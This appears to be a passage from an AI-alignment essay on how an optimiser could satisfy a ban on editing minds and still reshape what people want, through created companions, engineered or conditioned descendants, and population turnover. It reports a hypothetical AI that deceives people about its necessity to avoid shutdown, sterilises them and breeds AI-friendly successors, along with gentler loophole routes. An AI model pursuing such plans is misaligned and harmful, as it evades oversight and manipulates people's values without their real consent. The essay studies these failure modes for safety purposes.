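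Readers disputed several of these steps. One asked what was so bad about simplicity. Another thought that parenting and politics were both more complicated than romance, in which case losing romance would not lower the peak. The reader who had written about the space of minds also questioned whether an artificial partner had to be simple. He noted that the best chess player in the world might find a computer a more interesting opponent than any human, even though it has no feelings.

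Yudkowsky replied that someone who sympathises with a partner that feels nothing is either deceiving himself about a person who does not exist or has changed what he values. If he does not sympathise with it, he is missing out on human sympathy and on whatever closer bonds future technology might make possible. This argument is stronger than the one from complexity because, while a chess player needs only a good game, most people who want to be loved want somebody to love them, and even an intricate imitation does not give them that.

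Yudkowsky's alternative was to give both sexes "a few psychological nudges" to behaviour or desire. He was willing to bet that these could solve 90% (a guess) of the needless frustration in relationships for much of the population. Relationships would stay interesting because partners would not be tailored to each other. In the comments he imagined men and women negotiating the details. Men would become better at reading women's minds, and in return the difference in sex drive would be reduced more by raising women's than by lowering men's. He wanted any such changes to be soft and subtle, at least at first.

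One reader objected that nudging is just another name for modifying brains, and that Yudkowsky seemed to accept this only for ends he approved of. Another defended him, arguing that learning a skill also modifies the brain and that his nudges seemed more like learning than a lobotomy. A third asked what would happen to people who refused. They would either benefit from everyone else's changes without contributing or have the changes forced on them.

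A designer who adopts the editing ban has taken a side in this dispute, probably without meaning to. The ban sorts the options like this:

| Plan | Under the editing ban | Yudkowsky's view |
|---|---|---|
| Replace human partners with non-sentient ones | Allowed | A major step in the wrong direction |
| Separate the sexes and create sentient partners | Allowed | A failed utopia |
| Make small changes to people's desires | Forbidden | The better alternative |
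| Leave couples as they are | Allowed | Leaves a real problem unsolved |

An optimiser may not make a small adjustment to two people who want to stay together, but it may replace each of them in the other's life with a new companion. The ban might allow some nudges to the couple's behaviour in the form of ordinary advice, but it would rule out nudges to their desires, even if they begged for them, unless the designer had included an exception for consent.

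Lifting the ban would not produce Yudkowsky's remedy of gentle nudges either. Suppose a couple's satisfaction score is 0.7, and that gentle nudges would raise it to 0.85 and thorough rewiring would raise it to 1.0. An optimiser allowed to edit minds has no reason to stop at 0.85. The nudges appeal to Yudkowsky because they leave the partners recognisably themselves and still a little difficult for each other, but the satisfaction score includes neither of these qualities.

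### Changing the story one feature at a time

The story combines forced separation, a sentient companion and a decision nobody asked for, so it is hard to tell which makes the ending repellent. In the comments, readers began to consider these elements separately.

One reader imagined a version in which the AI didn't separate men and women, but introduced companions for both sexes into an otherwise unchanged Earth. He argued that this would merely double the number of genders, to everyone's benefit. It would prevent most of the losses that other readers had complained about, which included fathers, children, siblings and friends of the other sex, and a science fiction fandom split in half. In this version Stephen goes home to Helen and Lisa and can ignore the companions if he likes. His marriage might still fail, because he and Helen would both be surrounded by people built to be more attractive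 than either of them.

Suppose that Stephen is still separated from his wife but his new companion has no inner life. By the standards of Yudkowsky's essay, this is worse than giving him a sentient companion, who would have feelings that he could share. Yudkowsky said in the comments that he had imagined the verthandi with different personalities, and that men sometimes rejected them, after which they moved on. His argument from lost complexity is much weaker against partners like these. A reader of *Interpersonal Entanglement* had already predicted that most people would want sentient companions, and that the easiest way to build one who seemed sentient might be to build one who was. The reader saw no problem with this, because such companions would have lives of their own and take part in society like anybody else.

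The remaining objection is that somebody made the companion to order. This may wrong her, and it can also spoil the relationship for her partner. One reader said that he would want a created companion less because she existed to suit his tastes, however strong-willed and independent she was. Another asked him how much argument, neglect or abuse it would take to make him happy. But part of his complaint was about her origin, which an optimiser cannot change however stubborn it makes her. Someone who wants a partner who was not made for him can be satisfied with a created one only if he never finds out, and a rule against lying, like the one in the story, might make it impossible to keep this from him.

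The last change is to offer companions instead of imposing them. Yudkowsky wanted humankind to stay together for as far ahead as he could see, but he conceded that he could not argue that this wish should bind anyone who did not share it. Asking for consent would remove the cause of the outrage Stephen feels when he learns what the AI has done to his marriage.

Even when people consent to having a companion, their choice affects others. Each person who accepts one and loses interest in human partners leaves fewer partners for those who would prefer a human. If enough people accept, others who would have chosen a human a few years earlier may end up taking companions because nobody else is available. Another reader of the essay doubted that this has to happen. He wrote that people generally think it sad when someone has pornography in place of relationships, but not when someone in a healthy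 relationship also watches a little. He expected the same to hold for artificial partners.

Coercion therefore explains much of the story's horror, and separation explains much of the loss. Even without either, one objection remains: people might willingly withdraw from one another, a few at a time. This objection applies whether or not the companions are sentient, and an optimiser can cause this withdrawal without editing anyone.

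### Readers who thought the world an improvement

Many readers of the story would have accepted its world as it stood, with no ageing or lethal violence and the prospect of an eventual reunion. One reader doubted that he would find a reason to prefer the present world. Another thought that the scenario provided most of what humans care about, including survival, self-determination, happiness and meaningful goals, and that people look for something good enough rather than the best. Several compared it with the disasters that Yudkowsky usually warned about, in which everyone dies.

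Yudkowsky found these reactions "a bit shocking". He suspected that people were being contrarian and would have criticised the same world just as fiercely if he had called it a success. He also wondered whether women would have been as relaxed about a version told from Helen's side. But he admitted that he would probably press a button that swapped the present world for this one, because people are dying now and a world without ageing would leave more time to build a better AI. He added that most programmers as careless as the one in the story would get everyone killed.

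The two sides were partly answering different questions. The AI could have provided agelessness and safety from violence without creating the verthandi or separating any couples, so a reader might accept the story's world to escape death without approving of the companions. A fairer test would compare that world with an ageless, peaceful one in which Stephen still lives with Helen. Some readers did defend the companions on their own merits, and one said that Yudkowsky could keep his nudges as long as the reader got a partner who was both optimised and sentient. The commenters were self-selected and came from a single website, so their numbers are weak evidence of how most people would choose.

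### Consent to changes of mind in "Friendship is Optimal"

"Friendship is Optimal", a 2012 online novella by the pseudonymous writer Iceman, explores a softer version of the editing ban. An AI named after the *My Little Pony* character Princess Celestia runs an online game based on the cartoons. She aims to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies" by persuading them to upload their minds into the game permanently. According to the novella's entry on TV Tropes, a fan-written site, she may alter a person's mind only if the person agrees in speech or writing.

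The rule seems to allow the nudges that Yudkowsky wanted, but it also allows a request that horrified him. His essay describes a friend who hoped to spend a million years with catgirls. When told that he would get bored, the friend proposed modifying his brain so that he would not, and Yudkowsky replied with a scream. In Iceman's world, the friend could have made that change, since the AI will remove boredom for those who ask.

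A rule that people must ask before the AI changes them gives them little protection when the AI can arrange for them to ask. Lars, a businessman, spends a miserable first month as a pony before he has his mind changed to enjoy it. He then complains that Celestia should have arranged for him to choose the change himself, and she stares at him until he realises that she did. Consent to uploading need not be informed either, and Celestia gets Lars drunk to make him easier to persuade. Unlike the assistant in Carroll and colleagues' example, which ignored Alice's request, Celestia always obtains a genuine request, but she helps bring it about.

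She still creates new minds even though she is permitted to edit existing ones. Uploaded people live in separate worlds called shards, and she designs the inhabitants of each to suit the human in it. One man's shard has about twenty mares for every stallion, and Lars's has close to a hundred. This is the echo chamber for every mind that the reader feared, although nobody had to be moved to another planet.

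TV Tropes also describes how Celestia creates one of these companions, a shy unicorn called Butterscotch. A lonely student named David meets Butterscotch while he is still playing the game at home. At this point Celestia controls Butterscotch, as she does all the game's other characters. David defends Butterscotch from a bully, and they begin a romance. When he uploads, Celestia gives Butterscotch her own neural network, which makes her a separate mind. Butterscotch keeps most of her history, but Celestia removes some of it, including the constant bullying.

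This sequence combines reading desires with searching for a match. Celestia can try out a character on David, watch how he responds, and build a mind for the role only after he has become attached to the character. The consent rule gives Butterscotch no say in what she will want, because she has no mind until Celestia makes one. TV Tropes' *Fridge / Friendship is Optimal*, a companion entry on the story's disturbing implications, says that such ponies exist purely to maximise an uploaded human's values. Yet the story's author has said that Celestia values them as much as humans, so their own satisfaction may also count.

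Celestia sometimes changes the world to avoid changing a person. Her ponies are vegetarian, but she provides plants that taste of meat for people who would miss it. An optimiser that may edit people only under certain conditions has several ways to reduce the difference between what people want and what they have, and it can use whichever meets the least resistance.

### When a companion changes her partner

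People who live together change each other's habits, opinions and ambitions, and learn to want what the other can give. A companion chosen by a powerful optimiser would presumably change a person too, perhaps more effectively than anyone alive. Several readers of the 2009 story therefore thought the AI had broken its own rule. One wrote that the AI was modifying people's desires wholesale and that doing so by proxy made no difference. Another said she would regard being given a companion who could make her happy as a direct adjustment of her mind, or so close as to be no different.

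An editing ban that covered every influence a companion has on her partner's desires would be unworkable, since it would forbid the optimiser to introduce anyone to anyone. The designer needs a way to distinguish a companion who happens to change her partner from one selected for the change she will cause. The satisfaction measure alone does not make this distinction, because an optimiser that adds up satisfaction over time will treat a companion's effect on her partner's desires as another useful quality.

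Suppose the optimiser is choosing between two companions for a man over ten years. The first suits him as he is. He scores 0.8 with her every year, and his desires stay the same. The second suits him less well, and he scores only 0.5 in the first year. By the end of that year she has talked him out of most of his ambitions, and he scores 0.95 in each of the remaining nine. His total is 8.0 with the first companion and 0.5 + 9 × 0.95 = 9.05 with the second, so the optimiser picks the second, without ever touching his brain. Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob and the conspiracy theories has the same structure, except that here a person does the persuading.

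The remedy that Farquhar and colleagues tried on their simulated recommender would help here. The optimiser would score each companion as if the man's desires never changed. The first would score 8.0 and the second 10 × 0.5 = 5.0, so it would choose the first, who suits him now. That companion might still make him more cautious or more fond of cards, just as some drift remained among the recommender's users.

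*Constructive Alignment* proposes capping the amount of change, which requires a reference path showing how a person would have developed without the companion. For a man who would otherwise have stayed with his wife, that path includes all the ways she would have changed him. A single man has no obvious baseline, because almost any partner would have changed him somehow. The designer would have to decide how much influence is normal in a relationship, and people disagree about that even when both partners are human.

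The companion's honesty offers little protection. The verthandi in the story evidently means no harm and does not know what the AI predicts about Stephen. If she consoles him sincerely and he gradually stops missing Helen, she has manipulated nobody. But the AI intended that result, and it chose a sincere and consoling person because it could foresee it. A rule that covers only the companion's behavior would miss the AI's intention.

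### Experiments with AI companions

Chatbots provide a limited test of how artificial company affects people. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different ways of using ChatGPT for four weeks. Participants used text, a neutral voice mode or a more engaging voice mode, and they talked about personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

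Voice seemed at first to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less dependent. The clearest pattern was that in every condition, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent, and to socialise less. This fits the fear that artificial company draws people away from one another but does not prove it. Fang and colleagues assigned the kind of chatbot at random but let participants decide how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked more.

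Shorter experiments have been more encouraging. De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching online videos. In a further week-long study, the companion consistently reduced loneliness. Feeling heard explained much of the benefit. That result challenges Yudkowsky's dilemma, since it suggests that people can get at least some of the comfort of sympathy from a system that may feel none. He could answer that successful self-deception would also relieve loneliness.

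*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk et al., 2025) came closest to testing how a companion's design affects attachment. Its trials, with 3,532 people, varied how strongly a language model sought a relationship with its user. Moderately relationship-seeking models were the most appealing and produced the most attachment. After a month, participants showed signs of continuing to want the AI's company, but there was no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. An optimiser that scored companions by how much people wanted to keep seeing them would still have rated these companions a success.

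Participants in all three experiments knew they were using software. Nobody had searched a vast space of minds for each participant's ideal partner, and participants still had their families and friends. The studies lasted weeks, whereas Stephen faces decades. A created person would also make demands that a chatbot does not, such as wanting care when ill, and these might bind her partner to her more closely or make him less eager to have her.

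The same measures are also harder to apply to created people. A questionnaire can detect someone who is giving up time with other people for time with a chatbot, because the chatbot does not count as a person, but a verthandi presumably would. A few years after his arrival on Mars, Stephen could truthfully report that he was rarely lonely, saw friends often and had someone to confide in, and nothing in his answers would show that he had not seen his daughter since the AI moved him.

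## Descendants engineered or raised to want what is provided

Existing people die and others take their places. If an optimiser can wait, and can influence what these *successors* want, the population will gradually come to want what it provides. The optimiser doesn't need to find companions for anyone or alter any existing person's mind.

### How an average rises when nobody changes

A hypothetical population of 1,000 people has an average satisfaction of 0.5. Each year 20 of them die and 20 newcomers replace them. The newcomers live in the same houses and eat the same food as everyone else, but they want little more than that, so each scores 0.9. Nobody's score changes during their lifetime. In the first year the population loses 20 × 0.5 = 10 points and gains 20 × 0.9 = 18, which raises the average from 0.5 to 0.508.

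In later years some of those who die are themselves newcomers, so the rise slows. The general formula is:

average after *t* years = 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.98<sup>t</sup>

The 0.4 is the gap between the newcomers' score and the original average, and 0.98<sup>t</sup> is the share of the population that was there at the start.

| Years | Share who were there at the start | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
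| 0 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 35 | 49% | 0.70 |
| 70 | 24% | 0.80 |
| 100 | 13% | 0.85 |

These figures assume that the people who die each year are a random sample of everyone alive at the time. In reality, most people who die are old and arrived before the change, so average satisfaction would rise faster. If everyone lived exactly 50 years and the oldest 2% died each year, the average would reach 0.78 after 35 years and 0.9 after 50. But if contentment grew with age, so that those who died averaged 0.7, the first year's rise would be 0.004 instead of 0.008.

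An optimiser could get a similar result faster by adding contented newcomers without waiting for anyone to die, but the larger population would need more food and room. Replacing people only as they die keeps the population the same size and looks normal from the outside, since every population replaces its members.

This is possible because the satisfaction measure does not record who is satisfied. It would give the same readings if the original 1,000 people had lived on and become easier to please. In *Utilitarianism and beyond*, the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Bernard Williams (1982) found the same defect in utilitarianism, which judges actions by the total welfare they produce. They objected that it treats people as places where welfare is located, so individuals matter no more to the total than individual petrol tanks matter to a study of national petrol consumption.

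### What demographers know about turnover

Societies already change in this way without any optimiser. In *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change*, first published in 1965, Ryder (1985) argued that a society outlasts its members through "demographic metabolism", above all the yearly arrival of a new birth cohort. He believed that adults change little once their attitudes have formed, so a society relies on newcomers to transform it. He compared a society of immortals to a stagnant pond, as Striessnig and Lutz (2016) recount in *Demographic Metabolism at Work*. He also warned that turnover makes change possible but does not guarantee that the change is beneficial.

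In Singapore, for example, most women over 20 had never been to school in 1960. Thirty years later, people under 40 were approaching universal secondary education, while those over 50 were still very poorly educated because hardly anyone had gone back to school. Striessnig and Lutz also checked an older forecast of how many people in the European Union would come to see themselves as European in addition to their own nationality. The forecast, based on surveys from 1996 and 2004, was consistent with data from 2013 despite the economic crisis in between.

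Changes in a population's education are easy to attribute to turnover, because people rarely gain or lose a diploma late in life. Changes in opinion are harder to attribute, since adults can change their minds. Firebaugh (1992), in *Where does social change come from?*, separated the effects of population turnover and individual change on American attitudes to gender roles between 1972 and 1988. Both contributed substantially to the move away from traditional views, but turnover contributed steadily, while the effect of individual change varied erratically from one survey to the next. An optimiser with a long horizon would presumably value turnover more because it is steadier.

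Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, tested how often adults durably change their answers to survey questions. They used 183 questions asked of the same people three times, about two years apart, in an American survey. If people update their views, answers from neighbouring rounds should resemble each other more than answers from the first and last rounds. If each person has a settled disposition, the answers should vary around a fixed point, and the time between rounds should not affect how similar they are. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of 536 comparisons and updating in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. The evidence favoured updating in every group of respondents for only three questions, which asked about reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to a bar.

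Four years is a small part of a life, and an earlier study by the same two researchers had found signs of lasting change on some questions about gay rights. An opinion about gun ownership is also very different from a person's capacity to be satisfied. But if wants resemble opinions in how they change with age, the editing ban protects people at the age when their minds would have changed least anyway. An optimiser that focused on children instead of adults would then lose little by obeying the ban.

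The AI in Yudkowsky's story could not have relied on this route, because it had reversed ageing and prevented violent death. With almost nobody dying, it would have had to add people or, as it did, give the existing ones companions.

### A protected group that dies out

If the editing ban covers only people alive on the day it takes effect, the protected group shrinks as the table shows, to about half the population after 35 years and to nobody once the last of them has died. This happens without any breach of the ban. The ban places no limits on what the optimiser does to people born later. The optimiser does not have to design them well, since it can edit any who turn out to be dissatisfied.

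The obvious fix is to add each newborn to the protected group. The ban then never expires, but it protects newborns only after the optimiser has chosen their genes and, with them, much of their temperament, so every figure in the table stays the same.

The ban on altering existing people also protects the minds the AI has already created. Suppose that after 35 years the surviving original people conclude that the newcomers want too little, and ask the AI to give the newcomers the ambitions their grandparents had. The AI must refuse, because the newcomers are now existing people and this would alter their minds. A vote would not help much, because by then the newcomers are a narrow majority and are content as they are.

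A more ambitious fix would protect people before they are conceived, by forbidding the optimiser to give them wants they would not otherwise have had. A designer can at least try to estimate how an adult's preferences would have developed without the optimiser. There may be nothing to estimate for someone who does not yet exist, because without the optimiser the same parents would probably have had a different child. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

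### The coercive plan and the voluntary one

An online discussion in 2026 produced a detailed version of this route. It concerned a proposal to extend the constitution, a document that Anthropic uses to train its AI model Claude and that describes how the model should behave and why. Under the proposal, an AI would regard itself as part of humanity's "extended phenotype", a term from evolutionary biology for the things an organism builds that help its genes survive, such as a beaver's dam.

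A commenter's first worry was that an AI could follow every stated principle and still sterilise all humans while making them immortal. To avoid being shut down, it would persuade them that they need it to solve the fertility problem. It would then mass-produce genetically modified children with superior genomes, no clear relatives, and preferences that are friendly to AI and easier to satisfy. This plan doesn't rewire anyone's brain, though the persuasion would break a ban that covered deception.

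The proposal's author answered that the plan contradicts the evolutionary framing, because people without descendants have an evolutionary fitness of zero. He added that most people care about having children, so they would predictably be miserable without them. The commenter then revised the plan to avoid these objections. The AI could build the children out of existing people's genes, so that they were fully human and able to have children with anyone. It could also create them before it sterilised anybody, or skip the sterilisation, because the new people might outbreed the old. The commenter also asked how much it would matter to the fitness of ten billion people that they had not also raised two or three children themselves, if an AI had made a trillion people from their shuffled genes.

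This exchange shows that kinship is a limited safeguard, because it protects a family line, which can continue for centuries while its members come to want entirely different things. A couple with twelve contented, engineered grandchildren has done very well by evolutionary standards, even if those grandchildren don't want what the couple wanted.

The author's other defence was adaptedness. The proposal requires humans to remain able to live as hunter-gatherers, as farmers and in an industrial society without AI, so that survivors could rebuild after a collapse. Many human preferences suit people to those ways of life, and the author thought it would be hard to make people easier to satisfy without making them worse at surviving. This restriction is more useful because it limits what the descendants may be like, whoever their parents are. It would exclude people who wanted only what a machine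 could give them. It might not exclude people who felt hunger, fear and affection as strongly as anyone today but were seldom troubled by unfairness or thwarted ambition, since they could still be good at surviving.

The commenter next asked Claude whether the proposal ruled out the original plan. Claude agreed that it did, but described another plan that the proposal would allow, which involved no sterilisation or deception and led to much the same outcome. Birth rates are already falling in rich countries, and the AI helps with reproductive technology because people ask it to. Parents choose among their embryos using genetic screening that the AI recommends. People live longer and have fewer children, later in life. Over three or four generations, the population shifts towards traits the AI's recommendations favour, which might include lower aggression, more conscientiousness and being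 easier to cooperate with. The AI lets family networks weaken because preventing this would interfere with individual choices.

This change can happen in small steps. Suppose satisfaction depends partly on an inherited temperament that parents can screen for, and each generation's choices raise the average by 0.05. Four generations would raise it from 0.5 to 0.7, the level that abrupt replacement reached in 35 years. Parents would be choosing a slightly more cheerful child each time, and few would regard that as redesigning humanity. The trend also would not violate a limit on how far one person's preferences may shift, because each person's preferences could stay exactly where they began.

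After reading this version, the author was no longer sure that anything had gone wrong. It sounded like people choosing to use an AI's help to engineer themselves for better emotional intelligence, which the author thought most posthumanists would welcome. The commenter agreed that something close to the scenario could be wonderful, and thought the deeper problem was that the same words can accurately describe both a great outcome and a terrible one.

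The author still worried about feedback, because an AI that serves human values while also influencing them is helping to set its own target. The proposal mentions that values could freeze, that a change in one direction could encourage further change the same way, or that a series of individually sensible changes could drift until almost everything earlier generations cared about had gone. The author had no solution beyond adaptedness and doubted that it was enough. An AI cannot avoid the problem by having no influence, since it would then have to refuse to give anyone advice.

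Consent removes the horror of the first plan, as it did with companions. But the parents who consent are choosing for their future child, and each chooses only one embryo, so nobody chooses the average traits of the next generation.

### Upbringing instead of design

An optimiser could influence how children grow up instead of changing their genes. Unlike an embryo in its first days, a three-year-old has a mind to alter, so the editing ban could apply. Read literally, a ban that covers people from birth would forbid an AI to teach a child to read. Designers would have to make an exception for upbringing, which the optimiser could then use to raise children who want what is provided.

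Aldous Huxley's 1932 novel *Brave New World* depicts both methods. Technicians limit the intelligence of the lowest castes by depriving their embryos of oxygen. For embryos destined to work in tropical mines and steelworks, they pair coolness with harsh X-rays to create a lasting horror of cold. Nurses let babies of a low caste crawl towards books and flowers, then terrify them with sirens and electric shocks. Recorded voices tell sleeping children how glad they are to belong to their own caste. One of the world's controllers explains that by adulthood people "get what they want, and they never want what they can't get."

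In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, an earlier generation of managers conditioned the lower castes to love nature so that they would pay for transport to the countryside. They did, but once there they looked at the primroses and bought nothing else. The managers therefore replaced the love of nature with a love of country sports that require elaborate equipment. They chose whichever want best suited the economy, without considering whether flowers were good for anybody.

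The controllers' methods sometimes fail. A few of the cleverest citizens grow restless, and the controllers send them to islands. This removes the least satisfied people from the mainland and would raise average satisfaction there, much as a recommender system's average user satisfaction can rise when poorly served users leave.

A capable optimiser could shape what children want without harsh conditioning. It could choose their stories, playmates and teachers, and praise some ambitions a little more warmly than others. A good school might do any of these things, so a rule against cruelty would not prevent them.

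### The right to an open future

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed judging upbringing by whether it respects the child's right to an open future. This standard rests on what he called rights in trust, which *The child's right to an open future* (Darby, 2013) explains are rights that children cannot exercise yet but will be able to exercise when they are mature. A young child cannot choose a career or a religion, but adults can wrong the child now by making it impossible to choose later.

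A well-known test is *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, in which the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade and train them for farming life. Bandman's *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) presents the case as denying a 15-year-old the right to decide about her own education. The parents limited their children's skills but could not be sure of limiting their desires, and a teenager who longed to be a doctor would have felt the loss.

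Conditioning of Huxley's kind also removes that longing. An adult who has feared books since infancy will avoid a library even if it is unlocked. If the right to an open future requires only that options be available, this person's right has been respected. The right therefore has to include some ability to want those options. Since no upbringing leaves room for every want, this raises the question of which ones a child should be able to develop.

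Feinberg answered that parents should work with the child's own natural tendencies and help them grow. By this standard, conditioning is wrong, and the nurses should let the babies have the flowers they were crawling towards. But the standard gives no grounds for objecting when somebody has chosen the child's tendencies. If a designer made a child placid and incurious, she is following her nature when she ignores the library, and parents who pushed books at her would be working against it.

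Some philosophers doubt that children have a separate right to an open future. Millum, in *No right to an open future*, argues that whatever is justified in claims about such a right rests on the child's interests or on other uncontroversial rights. A designer could accept this and tell the optimiser to act in children's interests. But if a child's interests are just whatever satisfies the child, then children engineered to want what is provided would have their interests met. To rule out such engineering, the designer needs an account of interests that does not depend on what the child wants.

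### Wants that fit the options

*Adaptive preferences* are desires that have adjusted to what is available. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, took his main example from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If welfare is measured by satisfied wants, the fox loses nothing by being kept from grapes he does not want. But he stopped wanting them because he could not have them, so Elster argued that it is hard to justify keeping them from him by pointing to his preferences. The philosopher Richard Holton adds in a preface to the book that if people's preferences adapted without limit, whatever anyone did would satisfy them. The instruction to satisfy people's wants would then no longer give any guidance.

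Under the editing ban, existing people's preferences adapt only so far, but an optimiser can set the preferences of future people. Holton's limit is nearly real for them, because the optimiser can first decide what takes the fewest resources to provide and then produce people who want it.

Elster's fox is not quite like these people, because he once wanted the grapes, while the engineered child has given nothing up. According to Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, Elster counts a desire as adaptive only if it replaces an earlier one through a process the person does not control or notice, and he treats deliberate manipulation by somebody else as a separate category. Amartya Sen's cases are closer, since they include people who have learned through lifelong habit not to want something. In a 1944 survey near Calcutta, the year after a great famine, 45.6% of widowers described their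 health as ill or indifferent, compared with 2.5% of widows, though widows tended to be worse fed and in worse health.

Nussbaum met women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not consider themselves malnourished. Afterwards their discontent rose sharply, and they protested to the local government for water, electricity and a health visitor. Yet they were glad of the change and would not have gone back. An optimiser that maximised only their satisfaction might have cancelled the programme when their discontent rose.

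Yet these women could discover that they wanted clean water. Arguably, they had always wanted it, but it had not occurred to them that they might get it. An optimiser working on genes could aim for people who have no such hidden want, so that no information or experience of something better would change what they want. Critics of adaptive preferences often rely on the idea that people would choose differently if they knew more, but these people would not.

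Adjusting one's wants is not always a misfortune. Nussbaum points out that children who wish they could fly like birds drop the wish and are probably better off, and that a short adult does well to give up hopes of basketball stardom. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing, and distinguishes them from unworthy ones by the person's own appraisal. That test is sensible for someone who took up gardening after an injury ended a career in sport. It fails against an optimiser, which can produce the appraisal along with the preference, as the voices in Huxley's dormitories do.

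Nussbaum distinguishes giving up the wish to fly like a bird from learning to accept dirty water by asking what is being given up. Nobody is entitled to fly, but people have a right to health, bodily safety and equal standing as citizens, whether or not they have learned to want them. By her test, engineering people to be indifferent to clean water can be wrong even if nothing could disturb their indifference. The test would allow parents to choose an embryo likely to become a child who recovers quickly from disappointments. The drawback is that somebody must write down the central goods and defend the list, and designers resorted to guard clauses because they had no complete account of what matters, though a partial list might still be much better than none.

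### How this differs from raising a child

Parents do much of what the optimiser does. They teach children to like vegetables, to share the family's faith and perhaps to look forward to running the family shop. They discourage hopes they think will end badly. A child whom nobody influenced would probably not survive, and would not have purer wants. If it were wrong in itself to shape a person's wants before they can consent, all parents would be doing wrong.

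A mother who teaches her son to love music usually thinks that music will enrich his life, whereas the optimiser would teach him to love whatever was easiest to supply. This difference in motive matters less than it seems to, because a child raised for someone else's convenience can still live well. A shopkeeper may raise an heir partly to suit himself, and the heir may have an excellent life. Similarly, an optimiser might give children a love of walking only because paths are easy to provide, and the children would still benefit from it.

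The more important difference between parents and the optimiser is their power. Parents cannot control or foresee the world their child will live in, so they have reason to raise someone who can cope with several possible worlds. The optimiser controls both the descendants' wants and their world, so it can fit each to the other and gains nothing from giving them a curiosity they will never need.

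Parents also compete with other influences on their children. Ryder thought that formal education, friends of the same age and historical accidents all help to make each cohort different from the last, and he noted how prominent young adults are in wars, revolutions and technological change. Children raised to want the shop hear about other lives and leave. Parents' efforts can also offset each other across a society. If half of all families raised children who were 0.1 easier to satisfy than average and the other half raised children who were 0.1 harder, the average would not change. A single optimiser advising every family can change it, even if it influences each child less than the parents do.

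This suggests restrictions that do not depend on judging anyone's motives, such as keeping any one system from advising most families, or ensuring that children meet people it did not choose. Such rules would slow the process, but the optimiser would still have a reason to attempt it, because contented successors count towards its score.

A designer could remove that reason by counting only the people alive at the start. The optimiser would then gain nothing directly from making children easy to satisfy, or from feeding them. After 70 years, on the figures above, the measure would count only the 24% of the population who had been alive at the start, and everyone younger would depend on how much those people cared about them.

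## Whether making a satisfied being achieves anything

An optimiser that creates a being and satisfies the being's wants may have done it a great favour, or may only have created wants and then met them, which leaves nobody better off. Whether a designer should leave later generations out of the measure depends on which view is right.

### Making people happy and making happy people

In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Broome (2005) calls this the intuition of neutrality and thinks it is the most common one people have. On this view, a new person's effects on others, such as bringing her family enjoyment or using up resources they need, count for or against creating her, but the goodness of her own life does not. An optimiser scored this way would get credit for the ways a new being benefits others,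 but none for the being's own satisfaction.

Six years before the slogan appeared, *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (Narveson, 1967) contained an argument for it that closely fits the ten-person example. The king of Fervia announces that his people's happiness is about to rise sharply, because a city of extremely happy Martians will soon join the country. The average will rise, but no Fervian will be any happier. The king has only changed the group over which he takes the average. An optimiser that adds thirty contented newcomers to the ten people does the same.

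Narveson denied that newcomers gain by being created. He argued that "happier" compares two states, and a child has no state before birth to compare with the one after. He concluded that nobody's happiness has increased, so the child's happiness gives no moral reason to create the child. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart had said that he could not help preferring a universe of two million happy beings to one of a million equally happy ones. Narveson considered this preference a matter of taste, on which morality has no bearing.

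Others think the smaller universe lacks something of value. Carlsmith (2021), in *Making happy people is good. Just ask the golden rule*, holds that creating someone who will have a wonderful life does something very significant for that person. A case in Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* shows why this is hard to settle. Pressing a button would create Eve, a woman who would live 60 happy years, without harming or benefiting anyone else. If nobody presses it, Eve never exists, so she can't complain about not being created.

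Creating a miserable being is different, because a miserable Eve would exist and could complain. Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, defends this asymmetry. He argues that there is a strong reason not to create a life that will foreseeably not be worth living, but no reason to create one just because it would be worth living. Pummer, in *Adding Happy People*, believes that no defence of the asymmetry succeeds, and largely for that reason concludes that adding happy people makes the world better in one way. If he is right, an optimiser that creates contented beings has achieved something, even if its plan is wrong in other ways.

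### Satisfying desires and creating satisfied ones

The same dispute arises within a single life. John Rawls objected that anyone who values the satisfaction of desires must be ready to abandon attachments and loyalties whenever new ones promise more satisfaction. Brian Barry, in *Utilitarianism and Preference Change* (1989), replied that what matters is satisfying the wants people actually have. He adapted Narveson's slogan: "We are in favor of making desires satisfied, but neutral about making satisfied desires."

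Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, calls the two positions *proactive* and *reactive*. Both start from the theory that a person's well-being consists in getting what she wants. On the proactive view, she benefits from acquiring a new desire and having it met. On the reactive view, she can benefit only from the satisfaction of desires she already has.

Taken to its limit, the proactive view implies that we should use the "preference adjustment machine" that Zinke describes in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*. The machine deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and then gives her the strongest possible preference for whatever is true. If the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, she passionately wants it to have died on a Tuesday. The editing ban prevents using the machine on existing people but still allows it to create new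 subjects, which Zinke notes in passing would increase total satisfaction further.

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known case against the proactive view. In it, a man injects a woman with a drug so addictive that she will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. He gives her ample supplies, so she can always satisfy the desire at once. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful, and the rest of her life goes on as before. Over 40 years she would satisfy more than 14,000 extra strong desires, yet Parfit thought it implausible that the man had benefited her.

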